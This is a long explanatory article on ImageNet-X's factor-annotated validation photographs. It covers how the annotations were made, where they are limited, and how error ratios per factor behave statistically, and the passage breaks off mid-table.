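# Factor-Annotated Photographs and the Failures That Vision Models Share

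## Why average accuracy does not explain a vision model's mistakes

Factor-annotated photographs are test images for computer vision that carry two sets of human labels. Object labels name what the picture shows, such as a cow. Factor labels describe how the picture differs from typical pictures of cows. For example, the cow may be standing on a beach, facing away from the camera or behind a fence. A factor is any such difference from typical images of a class, including differences in pose, background, colour, texture and occlusion (something blocking the view of the object). Researchers can use the object labels to count a model's mistakes and the factor labels to find which kinds of picture they occur in.

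*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), the main collection of this sort, adds factor labels to the best-known test set in the field.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by noun. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and by August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset used for a recognition contest that ran every year from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used since 2012. It has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 for each class. Researchers keep the validation photographs out of training and use them to test models.

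The organisers found candidate pictures by searching Flickr and other search engines for class names in several languages, and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. They encouraged workers to accept cluttered and partly blocked views to keep the collection diverse. Each photograph received exactly one label, even if it showed other objects.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the class a model scores highest matches the recorded label. The ImageNet contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the recorded label is not among the model's five highest-scoring classes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, and gives a figure of about 5% for a trained human. *MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, the 2012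 winner, and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a much later network of the same general type. The best classifier that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) exceeds 91%. They observe that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, even though they judge about 12% of the recorded labels to be wrong.

### The kinds of model

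The two dominant architectures are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image and combines their responses layer by layer, from edges up to whole objects. ResNet-50 is the standard choice. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The two architectures now have about the same accuracy. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its large transformer and 85.5% for the best comparable convolutional network.

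Other family names refer to how a model learns. A supervised model learns from images with class labels. A self-supervised model, such as *DINOv3* (2025), learns from images alone, for instance by learning to produce similar internal descriptions for two altered copies of one photograph. Self-supervised learning is a form of pretraining, which is training on a large dataset before the model is adapted to a task or tested on one. To get ImageNet predictions from a self-supervised model, researchers commonly freeze it and train a simple classifier on its internal descriptions, using ImageNet's labels.

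In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images gathered from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has two networks that are trained together. One turns images into lists of numbers (vectors), and the other does the same for text. A batch of *N* image-text pairs has *N*² possible pairings, of which *N* are real. Training pulls the vectors of the real pairs together and pushes those of the other *N*² − *N* apart.

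CLIP can classify pictures without training on the test's classes, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the model converts the captions and the image into vectors, then picks the class whose caption is closest to the image. The text network cannot distinguish a construction crane from the bird by class name alone, and ImageNet contains both. Using the caption template instead of bare names added 1.3 points of accuracy, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

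These families overlap, which complicates any comparison between them. Radford and colleagues built CLIP models with both convolutional and transformer image networks. A CLIP model also differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in its use of captions, the amount of its training data and the source of that data. If the two fail on different pictures, knowing their families is not enough to tell which of these differences is responsible.

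Most training also includes augmentation, which means altering the training images by cropping, mirroring, recolouring or blurring them so that the model becomes less sensitive to such changes. The choice of alterations also varies between models. CLIP's training, for example, used only random crops.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs. In 600 of them nothing is out of the ordinary, in 200 the object appears against an unusual background, and in 200 something hides part of it. Two invented models each get 200 photographs wrong:

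| Kind of photograph | Number | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Unusual background | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Object partly hidden | 200 | 20 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

Both models have a top-1 accuracy of 80%, so they would tie on a leaderboard. In a different place, 600 of every 1,000 photographs might have unusual backgrounds, with 200 from each of the other two kinds. If each model keeps its error rate on each kind, model B still makes 200 mistakes, but model A makes 400. The average was correct for the mixture of photographs in the test set, but it did not show how accurate either model would be on a different mixture.

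Real models differ in this way too. Volkov and colleagues marked the ImageNet photographs in which naming the object requires reading text. On photographs with a single valid label, SigLIP2, an image-text model in the line of CLIP, scores 89.1%, and the convolutional network EfficientNetV2 scores 88.8%. On the 284 of these photographs that require reading, SigLIP2 scores 96.5% and EfficientNetV2 scores 82.0%. This 14.5-point gap comes to about 41 photographs out of 31,448, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy, which is too small to notice in the average.

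Two models with similar average accuracy can each be better at different tasks. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares frozen networks, including the self-supervised DINOv2-B and a base-size SigLIP2, which score 82.5% and 82.0% on ImageNet. DINOv2-B leads by 11 points at telling types of aircraft apart, while SigLIP2 leads by almost 3 at recognising dishes of food and at naming scenes. These tasks differ in their classes rather than in how the same class is photographed, so the results illustrate the general point about averages but provide no evidence about factors.

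### Shortcuts

We can expect errors to cluster partly because a model can get the right answer from the wrong evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A shortcut works because some cue happens to predict the label in the training data. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well on cows by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. The paper also cites a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network's predictions were fairly good until scans arrived from new hospitals.

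They also built a toy example that shows why an ordinary test set cannot expose the problem. A small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data perfectly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three would score equally well on a test set drawn in the same way as the training set. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

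*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for deliberately training several models that perform alike on ordinary test images but behave differently once conditions change. The more such models one can train, the less the data determines what any of them learned.

A factor describes a picture, while a shortcut describes how a model reaches its answer. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows will make extra mistakes on cows with unusual backgrounds. But extra mistakes on those cows don't necessarily mean that the model relies on grass. Cows on beaches may also be smaller in the frame or half under water, and a model might get them wrong for those reasons.

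### Three ways to study factors

The cleanest method is to take photographs that already have labels and damage them by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen kinds of damage, including noise, motion blur, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five strengths. If a model recognises the original photograph but fails on the foggy version, the fog caused the failure, because nothing else in the picture changed.

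The method is limited to changes that simple image processing can make. Software can add fog to a finished photograph, but it cannot easily turn the cow around or show more of a cow that the frame cut off. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to computer-made changes often carried over little or not at all to unaltered photographs from new sources. Scenes rendered from three-dimensional models, as in *MAPS*, let an experimenter control more than pixel damage, but they are not real photographs.

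A different approach is to collect real photographs that models misclassify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. The researchers downloaded pictures for each class and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety cut those to 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of these by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classifies about 2% of the full set correctly, while the researchers estimate human accuracy at around 90%.

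The photographs in ImageNet-A fool networks other than ResNet-50, which is good evidence that models share weaknesses. This reveals little about what those weaknesses are, because no photograph is labelled with the reason it is difficult. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that networks rely too heavily on colour, texture and background, but this is an impression for which they give examples and no counts.

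Other new test sets also lack a record of what makes any one picture harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes ImageNetV2, a new set collected by closely following ImageNet's original process. Models were less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. ObjectNet is a partial exception because its makers controlled background, rotation and viewpoint when they had people take the photographs, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains.

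The remaining method is to have people describe unaltered photographs. For ImageNet-X, annotators compared each validation photograph with three typical images of its class and ticked the factors on which it differed. The sixteen factors were: pose, partial view, blocking by an object, blocking by a person, multiple objects, smaller, larger, brighter, darker, background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style and subcategory (a distinct type or breed within the class). On a sample form, the annotator ticked "background" and "smaller", among others, and added "cow in water at the beach".

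Youbi Idrissi and colleagues set their collection beside eleven earlier variants of ImageNet:

| Dataset | What it contains | Only ImageNet validation images | Natural images | Entire validation set | Human factor labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | computer-made corruptions | no | no | yes | no |
| ImageNet-P | sequences of small alterations | no | no | yes | no |
| ImageNet-R | artistic renditions | no | no | no | no |
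| ImageNet-A | photographs that fool a ResNet-50 | no | yes | no | no |
| ImageNet-O | objects from outside the 1,000 classes | no | yes | no | no |
| ImageNet-V2 | new validation set | no | yes | no | no |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings | no | no | no | no |
| ImageNet-ML | several human labels per image | no | yes | no | no |
| ImageNet-ReaL | several human labels per image | yes | yes | yes | no |
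| ImageNet-ReLabel | several machine labels per image | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ImageNet-Stylized | images with random textures | yes | no | yes | no |
| ImageNet-X | human factor labels | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A few entries are debatable. For example, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Stylized both consist of altered validation photographs but have different entries in the first yes-or-no column. The last column, which matters here, is less debatable. Only ImageNet-X has human labels for many factors across the whole validation set, so researchers can use it to study the mistakes behind the headline accuracy figure on the same 50,000 photographs.

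This method does not control for other differences between photographs, as photographing the same cow once on grass and once on a beach would. The labels can show that a model makes many mistakes on photographs labelled "texture", but something else about those photographs may be the cause.

### What changes when accuracy rises

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues sorted mistakes by factor and found that models with very different designs and training had trouble with much the same kinds of picture. This was mostly true of more accurate models too. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the remaining mistakes follow much the same pattern, so the average alone does not show which kinds of picture a model still gets wrong.

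Suppose model A from the invented example has a successor, model C, that makes half as many mistakes on every kind of photograph. Its accuracy is 90%, and its error rate on unusual backgrounds, such as a cow on a beach, is 30%, down from model A's 60%. But both models' error rates on unusual backgrounds are still three times their overall rates. In the collection where unusual backgrounds are common, each model's overall error rate doubles, to 40% for A and 20% for C. Model C then only ties with model B, which it beat by ten percentage points on the original test.

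Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern early on with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs damaged by software. They scaled the errors so that AlexNet scored 100, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7, a clear improvement. But when they measured how much error the damage added to each network's error on clean photographs, they saw almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet, because the newer network's gains on damaged photographs came from being more accurate on photographs in general.

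How worrying a constant profile is depends on its cause. Models may share shortcuts, in which case their accuracy is more fragile than it looks. Some photographs may also be harder for both people and models, or the recorded labels may be wrong more often for some factors than for others. In either case, part of the shared weakness would come from the test. The evidence has to come from how the remaining errors are distributed. Perfect accuracy cannot settle the question, because a model with no errors on the validation set has none on any factor.

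## How people labelled the ImageNet-X images

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave annotators three typical images of each class, which they call prototypical images, so that annotators had something to compare each photograph with when deciding what was unusual about it. Annotators labelled the validation photographs and, in much the same way, a random 12,000 of ImageNet's training photographs.

### The three prototypical images

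The researchers chose the prototypical images using ResNet-50, a model that gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability for any photograph. For each class, they took the three correctly classified photographs with the highest probabilities. "Prototypical" therefore means that ResNet-50 gave the correct class a high probability, not that people judged the photograph typical.

The researchers also tested 115 models that are more accurate than ResNet-50 on the set of prototypical images. On average, these models classified 99.4% of the images correctly, missing about 18 of 3,000. The researchers conclude that all good models seem to agree on the set, which slightly overstates the result. The other models classify these images well, but using one of them to select the set might have produced a different three images per class. A model with 85% accuracy gets most photographs of a typical class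 right, and its top three could be any of those.

### The form

Annotators answered three questions about each photograph. They ticked the factors, then described their selections in free text and gave the primary difference in one word.

The annotator who described a photograph as "cow in water at the beach" ticked six of the sixteen boxes: pose, partial view, object blocking, smaller, background and colour. For the one-word summary, the annotator wrote two words, "beach, far-away". "Beach" explains the tick for background, and "far-away" explains the one for smaller. The object blocking the cow is presumably the water. Nothing in the text explains the tick for colour.

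Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also print three annotations from the validation set. For an artichoke, annotators ticked pose and background and wrote "top-view". For a sea lion, they ticked pose, smaller and background and wrote "Far-view, red ball". For a pitcher, they ticked colour, pattern and background and wrote "Antique, Victorian".

The table shows what each box means and how many validation photographs annotators ticked it for. The last column counts the photographs for which that box became the top factor, the single factor that the researchers treat as the main difference.

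| Factor | Meaning | Ticked | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | object in a different pose, or in a different place in the frame | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | background unlike those in the prototypical images | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | object has a different pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | object has a different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | a distinct type or breed within the class, such as a minivan among cars | 3,606 | 586 |
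| Smaller | object takes up only a small part of the scene | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | object has a different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Multiple objects | at least one other prominent object in the picture | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | the edge of the picture cuts off part of the object | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | object has a different texture, such as a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | the whole image has a different style, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |
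| Darker | darker lighting than in the prototypical images | 515 | 123 |
| Larger | object dominates the image | 390 | 151 |
| Object blocking | another object hides part of the object | 219 | 80 |
| Person blocking | a person or body part hides part of it, which can include hands holding it | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | brighter lighting than in the prototypical images | 95 | 45 |

The ticks add up to 118,203, or 2.36 per photograph, and 64% of them are for pose or background. Two photographs rarely have the same background or show an object in exactly the same position, so almost any photograph qualifies for these boxes. The paper puts both at around 80% of the validation photographs, but by its own counts pose reaches 80% and background only 71%.

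A fixed list of sixteen factors might leave out something important. To check for gaps, the researchers collected the annotators' most frequent one-word summaries, which include "close-up", "top-view", "grass", "black", "facing-left" and "person", and judged that all of them fit the list. This is some evidence that the list covers common differences. But annotators wrote their summaries just after reading the sixteen options, and some of the most frequent summaries ("pattern", "color", "background") repeat an option. Rare differences would not appear among the most frequent summaries. And "person" could belong under person blocking, multiple objects or background.

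### Choosing one top factor

With several ticks per photograph, one mistake by a model counts against several factors at once. For their main analysis, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept one factor per photograph. They used a language model from spaCy, a software library for processing text, to turn the annotator's free-text description into an embedding, a vector that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. They embedded the ticked factors too, and kept the factor most similar to the description. If *T* is the set of ticked factors, *d* the description and *e* the embedding, then:

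top factor = the factor *f* in *T* for which *e*(*f*) is most similar to *e*(*d*)

The cow's description is mostly about the setting, so the software ought to choose background over the other five ticked factors. Software made this choice for every photograph, and the paper reports no comparison with human choices. The method also depends on the ticks being right, since the software could choose only a ticked factor. If the pitcher's description was something like "Antique, Victorian", for example, the software had to choose colour, pattern or background, although subcategory or shape might have been closer to what the annotator meant.

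The researchers say that this step avoids over-representing factors that small changes trigger, such as pose and background. It cuts pose from 39,862 photographs to 15,031, but most other factors shrink too, because each photograph now has at most one top factor. Together, pose and background make up about the same share of top factors as they did of ticks, with pose going from 34% to 33% and background from 30% to 32%.

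The step has a much larger effect on some of the less common factors. About half of the photographs with a tick for "smaller" keep it as their top factor. The share is 16% for subcategory, 8% for style, and only 2% for multiple objects, or 41 photographs out of 1,837. The likely reason is that someone who notices a ball next to a sea lion writes "red ball", which a language model may well place closer to "color" than to "multiple objects". If so, the 41 remaining photographs are the ones whose descriptions happened to resemble the name of the box, which is a poor way to select photographs with several objects. An error rate measured on so few photographs is also imprecise. Object blocking falls from 219 photographs to 80, which is close to the average reduction, but it was already rare.

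The counts for the top factors add up to 46,027, which leaves 3,973 validation photographs without one. The paper does not explain why. It says very few photographs had no ticks, so most of the 3,973 probably had ticks but received no top factor.

An analysis that uses top factors can therefore cover different photographs from one that uses all ticks, even when both results are labelled "multiple objects". The choice matters more for the rare factors than for pose or background, which remain large groups either way. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated their main figures with all ticks and found that their main conclusions still held.

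### Do the training photographs have the same mix of factors?

The 12,000 training photographs were there to show whether models train on the same mix of factors that the validation set tests. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the two sets have similar distributions. The order of the four most common factors is indeed the same in both, but the shares differ:

| Factor | Validation photographs with a tick | Training photographs with a tick |
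|---|---|---|
| Pose | 79.7% | 86.2% |
| Background | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Pattern | 30.8% | 57.3% |
| Colour | 26.0% | 31.3% |
| Subcategory | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Smaller | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Style | 1.1% | 3.0% |

The other nine factors differ by less than one percentage point between the two sets. Annotators ticked pattern much more often on training photographs (6,871 of 12,000, or 57%) than on validation photographs (15,401 of 50,000, or 31%). They also ticked more boxes per photograph in the training set, an average of 2.90 compared with 2.36, and pattern accounts for about half of that increase.

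Youbi Idrissi and colleagues support their conclusion with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both sets had the same mix. The null hypothesis is that the mixes are the same. A small *p*-value means that counts this different would be unlikely if that were true, which is a reason to reject the hypothesis. But they write that they "cannot reject the null hypothesis that the two distributions differ", and give *p* < 0.01. This reverses the null hypothesis and treats a small *p*-value as a reason to keep a hypothesis. If the *p*-value is right, the test is evidence that the two distributions differ.

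A chi-square test on the published counts confirms that the two sets differ. Top factors suit this test better than ticks because each photograph has at most one top factor. The statistic for top factors is about 777 with 15 degrees of freedom, and anything above 31 is significant at the 1% level. Pattern contributes more than two thirds of the total, but the statistic without pattern is still about 128, against a threshold of 29. In samples this large, the test can detect differences too small to matter, so the shares in the table are better for judging the size of the differences. The two sets have fairly close shares for most factors but very different shares for pattern.

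Real differences between the training and validation photographs may explain part of the gap. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the validation photographs came only from Flickr, while the training photographs had other sources as well. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, add that the organisers collected the validation photographs up to three years later. They found that the training photographs for "canoe" are mostly of canoes, whereas the validation photographs are all of kayaks. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires, while the training photographs show a wider range. Annotators should tick differences in pattern or shape less often when one building dominates a class, at least if the prototypical images show that building too. But these two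 classes cannot account for the overall gap in pattern.

The labelling also changed between the two sets. For the training photographs, annotators had separate boxes for "pose" and "subject location", which the researchers later merged into one. Two boxes give an annotator two chances to notice a difference, which may be why pose is more common in the training set. It is less clear why separate boxes would affect pattern, unless the instructions or the annotators' habits also changed. To test whether the photographs or the labelling explain the differences, the same people could label a mix of photographs from both sets without knowing which set each came from.

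Comparisons between models use only the validation labels, so they do not require annotators to have labelled the training and validation sets in the same way. Consistent labelling is needed to argue that models fail on a factor because it is rare in their training data. If annotators' habits did change between the two sets, they may also have changed during the labelling of the 50,000 validation photographs.

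### What a tick means

A tick means that an image differs from the three prototypical images of its class, so it depends on which three were chosen. A cow on a beach gets a tick for background if the three prototypical cows stand on grass, but not if they stand on a beach. ResNet-50 is likely to classify photographs that suit its shortcuts most confidently, so the prototypical images may show the backgrounds and views it relies on. This does not make the labels wrong, but they partly record how an image differs from those that one network classifies most confidently.

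A missing tick is even harder to interpret. Annotators ticked "multiple objects" for 3.7% of the validation photographs. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the same photographs, they gave 33.3% of them labels from more than one ImageNet class, and earlier relabelling projects had done so for between 11.0% and 21.6%. The relabelling projects, however, counted objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes whether or not the prototypical images also contained them, and sometimes gave two labels to one object, such as a woollen cardigan. If the prototypical images of a computer mouse already show a keyboard, another photograph of a mouse with a keyboard doesn't differ from them in that respect. Many photographs without a tick for "multiple objects" must therefore show several objects.

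The counts for blocking raise a similar doubt. Annotators ticked person blocking for only 105 of the 50,000 photographs, although the definition allows for objects in people's hands and ImageNet has many photographs of things that people hold. Either the prototypical images often show hands too, or annotators ticked the box only when the blocking was striking. Either way, the group without the tick contains photographs in which a person covers part of the object.

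The "pose" label covers an object's position in the frame as well as its orientation. A cow that faces the same way as the prototypical cows but stands at the left edge of the picture gets the same label as a cow lying on its back. The validation labels cannot distinguish the two cases, so a model's accuracy on "pose" does not measure how it handles rotated objects.

Factors also occur together. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report Spearman correlations between the boxes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is 0.21 between pattern and colour, 0.18 between larger and partial view, and 0.13 between shape and subcategory. These correlations are weak but make sense. For example, an object that fills the picture is more likely to run over its edge. Choosing a top factor does not remove this overlap. If background is the top factor for the cow, the cow is still small, partly hidden and partly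 outside the frame.

The mix of classes also differs between factors. Photographs of dogs are less likely to have a tick for pattern (a correlation of −0.17) or colour (−0.11), and more likely to have one for pose (0.10). These correlations have the opposite signs for the group that contains clothing and home appliances. A model that is bad at telling dog breeds apart but has no trouble with unusual poses will therefore still make extra mistakes on photographs with a tick for pose, because more of them show dogs. Comparing photographs within a class avoids this problem, but each class has only 50 validation photographs, too few for most of the rarer factors.

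### How consistent the annotators were

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained the annotators and had several people review a subset of the labels, then had one person label each photograph. The paper doesn't report the size of the subset or how often the reviewers agreed. Its datasheet, a standard description of how a dataset was made, lists the use of a single annotator per photograph as the only source of error. That is hard to accept, because annotators had to decide how different a colour or shape must be before they ticked that factor.

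No later study seems to have had a second group of people repeat the ImageNet-X factor labels. The closest is *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), which reused the form and its sixteen factors to label about 14,000 photographs of household objects. Gustafson and colleagues hired ten annotators through an outside company and trained them with examples, and the company monitored the quality of the work. The annotators ticked an average of 3.2 factors per photograph, more than in either part of ImageNet-X, but the photographs were also different. Gustafson and colleagues collected second opinions on whether the object's name was right, but they report none on the factors.

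Volkov and colleagues mention ImageNet-X and added some labels, for example for reflections and for toys or drawings of an object, but they did not recheck the sixteen factors. Their experience suggests that a recheck would find disagreements. Their seven trained annotators could discuss difficult cases in a group chat, but the team still had to revise its guidelines several times. They say that annotators still differ, for instance in which objects they notice. Annotators can disagree even about the name of the main object. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling projects and found that more than one project had reviewed 57.2% of the validation photographs, but all the reviewing projects agreed on only 33% of the full set.

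Inconsistent ticks that fall at random mix ordinary photographs into every group and make the factors look more alike than they are. If annotators tick more boxes when a picture is confusing, the ticks will partly reflect how hard the picture is, and a factor may appear to cause trouble when it does not. Wrong ticks distort the rare factors most. Ticking a box wrongly on one photograph in a thousand would add 50 photographs to its group, which is negligible for pose but almost a quarter of the 219 for object blocking.

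Facebook Research's *Understanding model mistakes with human annotations of ImageNet* makes the labels public, along with code for loading them, so checking agreement would be fairly easy. The photographs would need to be chosen by factor, though, because a random sample of 1,000 would include about 800 marked for pose and only about 4 marked for object blocking.

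## How errors are counted for each factor

With these labels, a researcher can calculate a model's accuracy on the photographs that share a factor. That number means little by itself, because a model that is more accurate overall is usually more accurate on every factor too. Most papers therefore divide the model's error rate on the factor by its error rate on all photographs. Others compare its accuracy on the factor with that of models that do equally well overall. These methods can rank the same two models differently on a factor.

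### The error ratio

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues define the error ratio as:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the model gets photographs with that factor wrong twice as often as photographs in general. The invented model A made mistakes on 60% of the photographs with unusual backgrounds and on 20% of all photographs, so its ratio for background is 3.

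The same number also tells us how over-represented a factor is among a model's mistakes. Write P(error | factor) for the share of the factor's photographs that the model gets wrong, and P(factor | error) for the share of its mistakes that have the factor. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(error | factor) = P(factor | error) × P(error) / P(factor)

Dividing both sides by P(error) turns the left side into the error ratio:

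error ratio = P(error | factor) / P(error) = P(factor | error) / P(factor)

Model A made 120 of its 200 mistakes, or 60%, on photographs with unusual backgrounds. These make up 20% of all the photographs, and 60 divided by 20 is again 3.

Some papers subtract 1 and report the prevalence shift:

prevalence shift = (P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor) = error ratio − 1

In this form, the neutral value is 0 and the lowest possible value is −1. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use both forms. They report a vision transformer's ratios for its three worst factors as 2.02 to 2.11 in their main text and as +1.02 to +1.11 in their appendix. Gustafson and colleagues report the shifted value but call it the "error ratio", so their +0.88 for CLIP on texture corresponds to a ratio of 1.88. By their formula, a value of 2 means three times as likely, but they describe it as "2x more likely", which is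 easy to misread as twice as likely.

A shift of −1 means that none of the photographs a model got wrong had that label, often because the group is tiny rather than because the model is perfectly robust. For example, the vision transformer has a shift of −1.0 for both "darker" and "brighter" among vessels. Only 45 photographs in the whole validation set have "brighter" as the top factor, so there may have been hardly any bright vessels to get wrong.

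### The same ratio at different accuracies

Error ratios can stay the same while accuracy rises, as they did when the invented model C made half as many mistakes of every kind as model A. If the ratio for texture is 2, a 76%-accurate model gets 48% of the texture photographs wrong, and a 90%-accurate one gets 20% wrong. The gap between the error rate on texture photographs and the overall error rate also shrinks, from 24 percentage points to 10.

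The error rate has improved a great deal, so the model will fail on a shorn sheep much less often, but the ratio has not changed, so its remaining mistakes still cluster in the same places. Whether texture is still as much of a problem depends on which of these matters for the reader's purpose. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with the risk ratio, which divides the risk in one group by the risk in another. *What's the Risk* points out that risks of 0.2% and 0.1% give the same ratio, 2, as risks of 90% and 45%. A paper that reports error ratios should therefore print the error rates beside them.

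### How common factors get low ratios

No more than all of a model's mistakes can have a given factor, so P(factor | error) is at most 1, and the error ratio is at most 1/P(factor). For common factors this limit is low:

| Factor | Highest possible ratio, all ticks | Highest possible ratio, top factor only |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| Background | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| Pattern | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Colour | 3.8 | 8.1 |
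| Texture | 57 | 177 |

When every tick counts, a model that made all of its mistakes on photographs ticked for pose would have a ratio of only 1.25 for pose. Pose would rank below texture if texture had a ratio of 1.3.

The distortion appears well before the limit. If photographs with a tick for pose had twice the error rate of those without it, the error ratio for pose would be only 1.11. Four fifths of all photographs have this tick, so the overall error rate would already be close to the rate for pose. If a tick for texture also doubled the error rate, its error ratio would be 1.97, because texture photographs barely affect the overall rate. A ranking by error ratio would therefore put texture far above pose, although both have the same effect. For common factors, it would be fairer to compare photographs with the tick to photographs without it, as a medical risk ratio does.

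Counting only top factors raises the limit for pose to 3.3 but adds another constraint. Each photograph then belongs to exactly one group (counting those with no top factor as a group), so the ratios, weighted by group size, must average exactly 1. The twelve rarer factors together cover about 8% of the photographs. If their ratios averaged 2, the ratios of the remaining groups, which are mostly pose, background, colour and pattern, would have to average 0.91. A ratio just below 1 for pose is therefore weak evidence that a model handles unusual poses well, because it may only mean that the model does worse on some small groups.

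### How accurate models get high ratios

P(error | factor) is at most 1, so the error ratio is at most 1/(overall error rate). This limit is about 3.0 for a model with 67% accuracy and 6.9 for one with 85.5%. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* (Chao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent limit in medicine. If half of the people not exposed to a hazard get a disease, exposure can at most double the risk.

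Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compare the error ratios of two supervised models, both 85.5% accurate, with those of two CLIP models that are 66.3% and 67.0% accurate. They warn that the ratio is relative to overall accuracy, which differs by about 18 points between the two groups. For example, a 67%-accurate model that fails on every texture photograph would have a ratio of 3.0, and an 85.5%-accurate model would have the same ratio if it failed on 44% of them.

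Ratios drift upwards with accuracy even when no model is near the limit. The odds of a mistake are the number of mistakes per correct answer. Suppose that texture triples these odds for every model, compared with photographs in general:

| Overall accuracy | Error rate on texture | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 85.5% | 34% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 14% | 2.7 |

Texture harms all three models equally when harm is measured by odds, which is a reasonable standard, but the error ratio makes the most accurate model look the most fragile. A lower error ratio for a less accurate model is therefore not enough to show that the model handles the factor better, though this does not prove that odds are the right standard.

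Data-mining researchers, who look for items that customers tend to buy together, call the error ratio "lift". Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, give a formula for its upper limit that covers both of the limits above. In the terms used here, the limit is 1 divided by the larger of P(factor) and P(error). In their example, two rules both have a lift of 1.95, but the highest possible lift is 2 for one and 10 for the other, so they argue that the two results should not be read in the same way.

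Their remedy is to rescale the lift to show where it falls between its lowest and highest possible values, which gives 0.975 and 0.195 in the example. This works less well for comparing models. For a rare factor, the error ratio can be at most 1/P(error), and its lowest possible value is usually 0. Rescaling therefore divides the ratio by 1/P(error), which gives P(error | factor), the plain error rate on the factor. This cancels the adjustment for overall accuracy, which was the reason for using a ratio.

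### Sampling error in small groups

An error ratio from a small group could easily have come out differently with other photographs. Take 80 photographs, the number with object blocking as the top factor, and a model with 84% overall accuracy and a ratio of 2. The overall error rate is 16%, so the model gets 32% of the group wrong, or about 26 photographs. The standard error of that rate is:

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 80) ≈ 0.052

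A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) in each direction, which gives error rates from 21.8% to 42.2%. Dividing by 16% gives ratios from about 1.4 to 2.6. The overall error rate comes from 50,000 photographs, so its own uncertainty is negligible here. For the same model and the same ratio of 2, other groups would have these intervals:

| Group | Photographs | 95% interval for a ratio of 2 |
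|---|---|---|
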